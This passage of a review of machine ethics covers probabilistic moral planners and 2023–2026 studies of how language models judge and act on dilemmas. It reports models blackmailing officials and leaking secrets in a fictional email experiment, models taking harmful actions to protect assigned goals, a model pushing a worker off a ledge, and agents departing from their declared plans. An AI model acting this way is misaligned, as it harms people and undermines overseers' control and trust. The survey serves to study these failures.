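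Here the planner recommends stealing despite the ban, probably because Hal usually dies before he can steal anything. To steal, he has to avoid arrest and survive two 10-minute steps. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128, which matches the amount the ban adds to the score (0.237 − 0.109). Waiting is indefensible in almost every outcome because Hal's chance of surviving all 20 steps is about one in 90 million. The ban therefore has little effect because most attempts at theft fail, but a high chance of failure is a strange reason to permit theft.

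Kolker and colleagues suggest that stealing scores above zero without the ban because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway. But their second question seems to rule this out, since no other policy gives Hal better prospects. The score fits another explanation, that Hal takes the insulin and Carla dies during the remaining 18 steps, which gives 0.128 × (1 − 0.9¹⁸) ≈ 0.109.

Two further runs added a limit on costs. Without one, an agent that manages a company's investments might keep donating to charity until the company went bankrupt. Across all seven runs, the planner took between 43.6 and 59.2 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop, but the model has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the search had to examine at least 84% of them. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner for small problems that need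 close ethical scrutiny, and suggest sampling histories or looking fewer steps ahead to make it faster.

### How far ahead to look

A planner can miss a harm if it looks fewer steps ahead. If it stopped one step after the theft, Carla's risk of death would appear to be 0.1, but over the remaining 18 steps it is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.85. A horizon that ends when Hal gets his insulin would leave out most of the theft's effect on her.

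Some models have no fixed horizon but give later effects less weight. Kanwal and colleagues define the ideal moral value of a course of action as Σ γᵗU(*s*ₜ), where U(*s*ₜ) is the welfare in the state at time *t* and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An agent with limited resources cuts the sum off after *H* steps. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite and limits the error from cutting it off. But if γ is 0.9, a death 20 steps away counts 12% as much as a death now. It is hard to see why a death should matter less because it happens later.

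Hansson proposed looking far enough ahead to compare the options fairly. Suppose someone can choose between €10,000 in a month and a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning €30,000 in a year. Looking only one month ahead would count the €10,000 but leave out the possible winnings, so the comparison should extend to the draw. He thought we can usually ignore the distant future, because the effects of choosing one option over another become too uncertain to favour either. This seems less safe for irreversible harms, such as the extinction of a species, whose effects do not fade.

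### Where the probabilities come from

The modeller supplies every probability in the insulin and library cases, and small errors can reverse a verdict. In the third row of the library table, the system should not recommend the book if the chance of discovery is 5%, but should if the chance is below 4.8%, and nobody could estimate that chance so precisely.

Kolker and colleagues also accept verbal estimates, using a scale that the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent published in 1964. On that scale, "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5 points. This range includes values above and below 4.8%, so the program cannot settle the question if a user describes discovery that way. A robot with a simulator could estimate some probabilities by running it many times, but the simulator's errors would carry over into the estimates.

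Hansson held that unreliable probability estimates should change the moral verdict. If a doctor has good evidence that one drug cures 80% of patients and another 70%, they should normally prescribe the first. If the evidence is weak, either choice may be permissible. The planner cannot represent this difference, because it treats a probability of 0.8 the same way whether it comes from a large trial or a guess.

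### Judging only from the end

Hansson wanted people to judge a decision from moments along the way as well as from the end. Kolker and colleagues' programs evaluate it only from the end. They can still record that a rule was broken earlier, but the planner adds up harms and benefits over the whole history, so a later benefit can cancel an earlier harm. Kolker and colleagues ask whether an agent may ignore making someone unhappy if it compensates them before the end. The agent might have had no defence if its decision were judged from the moment when the person was unhappy.

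The programs also don't examine how a harm came about. Hal needs Carla's insulin but not her death, so her death would be a side effect. If he had to kill her to get it, but the probabilities and utilities stayed the same, the utilitarian comparison wouldn't change. In the library case, Kolker and colleagues argue that the recommendation violates double effect because misusing the data is the student's means of passing. They wrote that conclusion into the program as a forbidden state instead of deriving it.

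A program could use the deletion test to derive whether a harm is a means to the goal, but the test would need a new definition if outcomes are uncertain. When outcomes are certain, removing a harm either makes the goal fail or leaves it intact. Under uncertainty, removing the harm might lower the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.6, and someone would have to decide whether that drop is enough to make the harm a means.

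## Language models that judge and plan, 2023 to 2026

Every planner described so far works from a handwritten model of the available actions, their effects and sometimes their probabilities. A language model doesn't need such a model. It is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Anyone can explain Hal's situation to it in plain English and ask what might happen if he takes Carla's insulin. It can also discuss a gas leak in the smart home, even if the designers wrote rules only for a fire.

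Unlike planning models, language models do not explicitly mark goals, means and side effects. In a planning model, a program can delete a death from an action's effects and run the plan again. A language model computes its answer from billions of numbers, none of which is labelled "intended". It can write that a death would be only a side effect, but that statement may not reflect how it reached its verdict. Researchers therefore have to infer what a model treats as a means from its verdicts, stated reasons and actions, as Ward and colleagues did when they tested GPT-4 for intentions.

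Language models can now act as agents as well as answer questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, a program that gives the model information, carries out the model's tool calls and repeats this until the task is done.

### Do models separate means from side effects?

The most direct test keeps the outcome the same and changes only whether the harm helps cause it. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) did this with causal graphs, or diagrams of what causes what. One of the three features it varied was whether the harm was a means or a side effect. A language model filled in the details of each graph to produce many stories. Human participants and two language models judged a subset of the stories, and the features influenced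 the judgements of both. The models' verdicts can therefore respond to the distinction, but this does not show that a model would track it while pursuing its own goal.

In a larger study, *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) examined the reasons that models give. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The groups contained one to five people and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. Another language model sorted the stated reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight were deontological, such as treating everyone equally.

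The researchers asked for the reasons either before or after the decision. The table below shows their averages across all models. The last column runs from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger).

| Order | Consequentialist reasons | Deontological reasons | Saving the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 53% | 47% | 0.79 |
| Decision first | 62% | 38% | 0.64 |

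Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning before a decision as mainly deontological, but on these averages it is almost evenly balanced. When models decided first, they saved fewer people and then gave more reasons about consequences, and those reasons were less closely correlated with the choices. An explanation that a model gives after acting is therefore weaker evidence of why it acted than reasoning it wrote beforehand, though even that reasoning may leave out what produced the choice.

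The study cannot show whether models object to using people as a means. The car would still spare the first group if the other side of the road were empty, so every death is a side effect by the deletion test. None of the eight deontological reasons concerns using a person as a means. A model could give only deontological reasons in these dilemmas and still judge the bystander and footbridge cases alike.

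### Rules that models will not follow

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would apply a moral ranking that the experimenters chose. They wrote 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, robots and conflicts between people. The ten models were small or medium-sized, with between 4 and 26 billion parameters.

Each ranking is an ordered list of rules. The Utility ranking minimises harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. The Dual-Process ranking puts a ban on direct physical harm above minimising total harm, first for humans and then for the others. If a model's choices satisfy rule *i* to a degree M*ᵢ* between 0 and 1, its score is

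M = Σ *wᵢ*M*ᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *w*ₖ = 1 and *wᵢ*₋₁ = (*wᵢ* + … + *w*ₖ + 1) / β.

The number β sets how much the satisfaction of a higher rule has to change to outweigh everything below it. If β is 1, three rules have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so fully satisfying the first counts for more than fully satisfying the other two combined.

Every model faced each dilemma both with and without a ranking in its instructions. In four of the dilemmas, sacrificing one person would save five, and the Utility ranking required the sacrifice.

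| Required act | What the models did when told to follow the Utility ranking |
|---|---|
| Throw a switch | All ten did it in over 90% of runs |
| Push a man off a footbridge | Nine of the ten declined in over half of runs |
| Throw a passenger out of a lifeboat | Compliance collapsed |
| Take a healthy patient's organs | Most let the five die |

This resembles double effect, since the death is a side effect in the first case and a means in the second and fourth. The lifeboat case fits less well because the models resisted that act too, even though the boat only needs to be lighter and the passenger's death is therefore a side effect by the deletion test. The four acts also differ in bodily contact and in how closely they resemble things that safety training teaches models not to write about. Singh and colleagues favour the explanation based on safety training. To separate it from an objection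 to harmful means, they would need cases such as the drop man, where the agent uses a death without touching anyone.

Singh and colleagues sorted every combination of model, dilemma and ranking from all 90 dilemmas into three groups. Models chose the act that the ranking required in 24% to 28% of cases even when the instructions left the ranking out. In other cases, they chose it only when the instructions included the ranking. The rest were "uncorrectable", because the model chose wrongly either way. Mistral Small had the lowest share of uncorrectable cases, at 14.0%, and Command-R 7B had the highest, at 27.4%.

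In one uncorrectable case, a fire threatened a maintenance worker and four prototype robots. The instructions put human safety first, but Command-R 7B broke that rule by choosing to push the worker off a ledge. Its stated reason, that the robots could help rescue people in the future, was also based on human safety.

Most people would want a hospital's system to refuse to kill a patient for organs, whatever its instructions said, so such a refusal is not obviously a failure. Singh and colleagues say they do not want users to be able to override safety behaviour, and that they were testing whether a model applies a stated principle or just avoids anything that looks harmful. GPT-OSS 20B declined to answer 28.9% of the medical prompts. The benchmark counts declining to answer as doing nothing, which is usually the option in which more people die.

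Two of their other results are harder to interpret. Without instructions, nine models scored highest under the Dual-Process ranking, which the researchers take as a sign of a deontological default. But they warn against comparing scores across rankings, because some are easier to satisfy. Adding the ranking to the instructions raised average scores by only 0.01 to 0.05, although it reportedly corrected about half of all cases. We would expect so many corrections to raise the averages more.

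### Does the same model give the same verdict twice?

A planner applies its principle the same way however someone describes the problem in English. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether language models do too. They used four scenarios, such as lying to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her late husband. For each, they wrote three prompts in the spirit of each of three ethical theories: deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three small models each answered all 36 prompts, giving 108 responses. The researchers then used another model to help translate the responses into logical formulas and compare them in pairs.

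The study's headline inconsistency rate of up to 78% comes from the dementia scenario under deontology, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all four scenarios, the deontological rate was 25% (nine of 36 pairs), and two scenarios had no conflicts.

Even the lower figure may overstate the problem. In one prompt for the dementia scenario, the question is whether lying is right when it breaks a duty. In another, it is whether telling the truth is right when that would put a rule above protecting a vulnerable person. The two questions are about different acts. In the worked example, the verdict depended on motives and consequences in one answer and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. Nokhiz and colleagues treat the two answers as inconsistent because they are not equivalent, but a person could hold both views without contradiction.

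The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare. Repeating it with language models gives better evidence that wording matters. According to van Duijn and colleagues, larger models' choices agree closely with average human preferences but are exaggerated, almost all-or-nothing, and change with the language of the prompt.

### From judgement to conduct

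A model's sound judgement is of little use if the model doesn't act on it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from several developers handled email at a fictional company. The models started with harmless business goals, which then conflicted with a change in the company's direction. Some models from every developer blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors, although they scored well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement.

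A good average score doesn't prove that a model would have condemned that particular act of blackmail. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses a stricter measure. It asks a model, as an observer, what would be right in a scenario, then makes the model the agent in the same scenario and records what it does. A mismatch means the model contradicted itself, so the measure needs no outside standard of right and wrong. The paper argues that post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, determines whether the model does what it judged to be right.

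The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model often called an attack harmful when asked, but that telling it the target was real did not make it attack less often.

Judgement and conduct can also diverge over several steps. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) follows medical decisions from judging how responsible a patient is for their behaviour, to judging whether that behaviour caused the disease, to choosing who receives treatment. Comparing models with people at each stage can show where they begin to differ.

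### Harmful acts that protect a goal

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) examined what a model's decision depends on when it must either take a harmful action or lose an assigned goal. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 such conflicts and gave them to one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

The harm in every conflict is a means, because it is the only way to keep the goal. Double effect would therefore forbid it however much the goal mattered. To see whether the model followed any such rule, Jaipersaud and Creager first had it compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave a scale of importance and a scale of severity. They then predicted its choices from

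D ≈ α + β_G G − β_H H,

where G is the importance of the goal and H the severity of the harm. D measures how strongly the model favours the harmful answer over refusal, and is negative when it favours refusal. The three constants come from fitting the formula to the data.

The formula explained 56% of the variation among conflicts not used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. This model seems to have weighed goals against harms, so a more important goal made it more willing to do the same harm, which would not happen under a strict ban on harmful means.

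They also checked whether the model's actions matched its choices. The model picked one of two options with a single word or letter, then acted by calling a tool. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after choosing it, and about 3% of the time after refusing. The setting was narrow, though. The model had just been asked which option to take, not which was right, and its answer was still in its context when it acted.

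The model acted very differently in the same conflict depending on how it encountered the conflict. The next table covers 94 of the conflicts, which the researchers turned into fictional workplace scenarios.

| How the model met the conflict | Rate of harmful choices or actions |
|---|---|
| Story, with a choice between two labels | 37.5% |
| Story, with a free-text answer | 47.8% |
| Story, with a tool call | 73.8% |
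| Mailbox, told that the harm is the only way to keep the goal | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, with the relevant messages open but no such hint | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, with the messages still to find | 2.8% |

The last row shows a low rate of harm, but in 84% of those runs the model neither did the harm nor refused to do it. It refused in only about 13%. Of the runs that reached a decision, about one in six were harmful. A more capable agent would find the messages more often, so a low rate of harm in a weak model is poor evidence that a stronger one would be safe.

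These figures also make it harder to infer what a model intends. An agent in a planning model has the same goals and values however we ask about them. But in these results, asking for a tool call instead of a sentence raised the rate of harmful responses by 26 percentage points, even though the goal, the harm and the facts stayed the same.

### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

If an agent writes down its plan before acting, we could check the plan for harmful means, but that helps only if the agent then follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans for ordinary tasks and then choose their actions one at a time, with the plan in view. A program counted the plan as followed if every step it could check happened in the declared order.

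| Tasks | Plans followed, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 42–68% |

On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 followed 39% of its plans with four or five steps, but only 6% of those with more than ten.

Leaving a plan is often sensible, since an agent may discover that a drawer is empty or a web page has changed. But any departure matters for a moral check, because the verdict applied to the original plan. The test also allows extra actions between the planned steps, which suits ordinary tasks better than moral ones. An agent that followed every step but also deleted someone's files along the way would still pass.

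Oota and colleagues then replaced the general loop with programs that each enforce one kind of plan. One program, for example, follows a fixed list of steps, and another revises the list after each step. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs, so holding an agent to the structure of its plan need not make it less useful. But the models were poor at choosing which kind of plan a task needed. On every benchmark, each model would have done better by always using the kind that worked best for it there.

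### Checking plans against a formal model

An agent that sticks to its plan can still fail if the plan is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, checked for this by giving each task a hidden planning model. The language model reads a description in English, which includes rules such as that a server can take on more data only if it has space. A program has the same rules in PDDL, the planning language Principles2Plan also uses, and checks whether each action is possible and whether the goal is reached.

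Four language models attempted 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable, in an offline and an online version. Offline, a model wrote a whole plan or declared the task unsolvable. Online, it acted step by step through tools, could inspect the current state at any time, and failed at once if it tried an impossible action.

The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline but only 40% online, although the online version should be no harder. An online agent can read the description, work out a complete plan as it would offline, and then carry it out. With *c* calls for reading and *T* steps in the plan, this takes *c* + *T* + 1 calls, including one to submit the result, and the budget allowed enough calls for a plan of the shortest possible length. Most failed online attempts ended with an impossible action, and the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected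 it.

Agents recognised an unsolvable task in fewer than 10% of attempts. This weakness could also matter morally, because ruling out every plan that uses harm as a means makes some goals unreachable, and an agent that can't recognise this may keep trying until it finds a forbidden route. The study did not test this, since its tasks contained no moral rules. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is old and small, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but the same method of checking would work for any model.

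The method could also support a moral test, because a program can apply the deletion test to an agent's plan once the plan is a sequence of actions in a formal model. That test would require moral values, which these hidden models do not have.

### A separate module for moral reasons

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose adding explicit reasoning around an agent instead of inside it. They argue that most current agents fold moral limits and task performance into a single opaque policy, which leaves nobody able to inspect, dispute or verify the moral part. GRACE divides the decision among three modules:

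1. The Moral Module reads the situation and derives which types of action are permissible, such as "report a risk of harm".
2. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action of a permitted type, such as calling a certain number.
3. The Guard checks that the action really is of a permitted type and blocks it if not.

The Moral Module works with reasons, which are facts that count in favour of a type of action. A rule called a default links each reason to an action, and a priority order settles some conflicts. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapist that starts with two defaults: if information is sensitive, protect it, and if the patient expresses a wish, follow it. The second default takes priority.

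A patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Because their location is sensitive, the module has the therapist protect it, and the therapist does nothing. A human overseer, called the Moral Advisor, objects that the harm was foreseeable and the therapist should have reported it. The module adds a third default, that foreseeable harm is a reason to report, and ranks it above protecting sensitive information. Nobody had to write every rule in advance, and the system can apply the reason for the correction to similar cases.

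Next, the patient says the same thing but asks the therapist not to intervene. The theory includes no priority between following a wish and reporting a risk, so the Moral Module permits both, and the Decision-Making Module chooses. Jahn and colleagues see this as useful flexibility, because the original agent can estimate how real the danger is. But it leaves the hardest moral question to the module designed to pursue the task, which separating the modules was meant to prevent. The advisor could add a priority, but would first have to notice that the theory lacks one.

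If the therapist decides to report the risk but tries to call a number that doesn't belong to an emergency service, the Guard can block the call. That check is simple, but deciding whether a message makes harm foreseeable is much harder, and GRACE may rely on a neural network to interpret what it observes. If the network misreads the message, a formally correct argument would still lead to the wrong act.

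GRACE does not derive means and side effects either. Its defaults link facts to types of action, so it would forbid using someone as a means only if it had a default against doing so and a way to recognise such cases. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but had not yet evaluated the full system.

### Steering an agent while it acts

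A less demanding way to add moral control is to adjust the probabilities of an agent's actions. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based adventure games that other researchers released in 2023. Annotations mark which choices involve killing, deception, stealing and other violations. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning to score points and were not language models. Small language models, used as classifiers, supplied the moral judgement by reading each scene and predicting which violations each choice involved.

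For each action *a*, the method mixes two probabilities:

π(*a*) = (1 − α) P_agent(*a*) + α P_classifier(*a*).

At α = 0 the trained agent decides alone, and at α = 1 the classifier does. If the trained agent would kill a guard with probability 0.9 and the classifier gives killing a probability of 0.2, the shaped agent kills with probability 0.55 at α = 0.5. Unlike GRACE's Guard, shaping makes a bad act less likely without forbidding it.

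Mujtaba and colleagues tested agents on ten games. The table gives points as a percentage of the maximum, and violations relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100. Each shaped agent targeted one kind of violation. The third column is the average over all the shaped agents, and the last column covers only those that targeted killing.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing |
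|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Shaped, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
| Shaped, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |

Shaping can sharply reduce the violation it targets without retraining the agent, but at α = 1 the agent scores no more points than one that chooses at random. The agent trained with a penalty for harm committed slightly more violations in total but kept almost all of its points, so it is arguably the better compromise wherever retraining is possible.

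Reducing one violation can also increase another. Killing and deception were negatively correlated, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. The method works in reverse too. When Mujtaba and colleagues set the classifiers to favour violations, killing and deception by the penalty-trained agent rose almost to the level of the agent trained only for points. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot had the same weakness, and changing one line of its code made it harm the person it was built to help.

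One of the labels in these games is "intending harm", and shaping against it cut such choices from 172 to 47 on the same scale. The program responds to intention only because it learned from examples that people had labelled. It predicts the label from the text of the scene and the choice, without working out what the harm contributes to a goal. In that respect it resembles the trolley programs of 2007, whose modeller wrote the label "intentional" into a rule, but the classifier can also label scenes that nobody has marked.

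### Learned judgement or explicit models?

The argument for learned judgement is that an agent may meet too many situations to write rules for. Jahn and colleagues point out that a purely rule-based system needs rules that already capture all the moral complexity of its setting, which is hardly possible for a general-purpose assistant. A system that learns from examples doesn't need such rules. Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgements by members of the public, accurately predicted such judgements in cases that no programmer had encoded. A learned model can also take account of facts that a modeller forgot, such as the benefit to people of leaving a burning house, which HERA had no way to represent.

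But Delphi also had systematic biases, and nobody could trace them to a rule and correct it. When the smart home, which used an explicit model, refused to evacuate its occupants, its designers could find the condition responsible. A model checker can also prove that an explicit agent follows its principle in every case the model covers, whereas tests of a language model cover only the prompts that someone tried. The deletion test, too, requires an explicit model.

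Language models can be combined with symbolic reasoning. Jahn and colleagues cite research that made Delphi's verdicts more consistent by combining it with symbolic moral reasoning. In a planner, a language model could describe the situation and propose plans, an explicit program could test each plan for harmful means, and a harness could restrict the agent to the plan that passed.

The verdict would then depend on how the language model describes the case, which brings back the problem of closeness. Whether the man's death in the footbridge case counts as a means depends on how the description divides up the facts, and a model whose answers vary with wording might divide them so that it counts or so that it doesn't.
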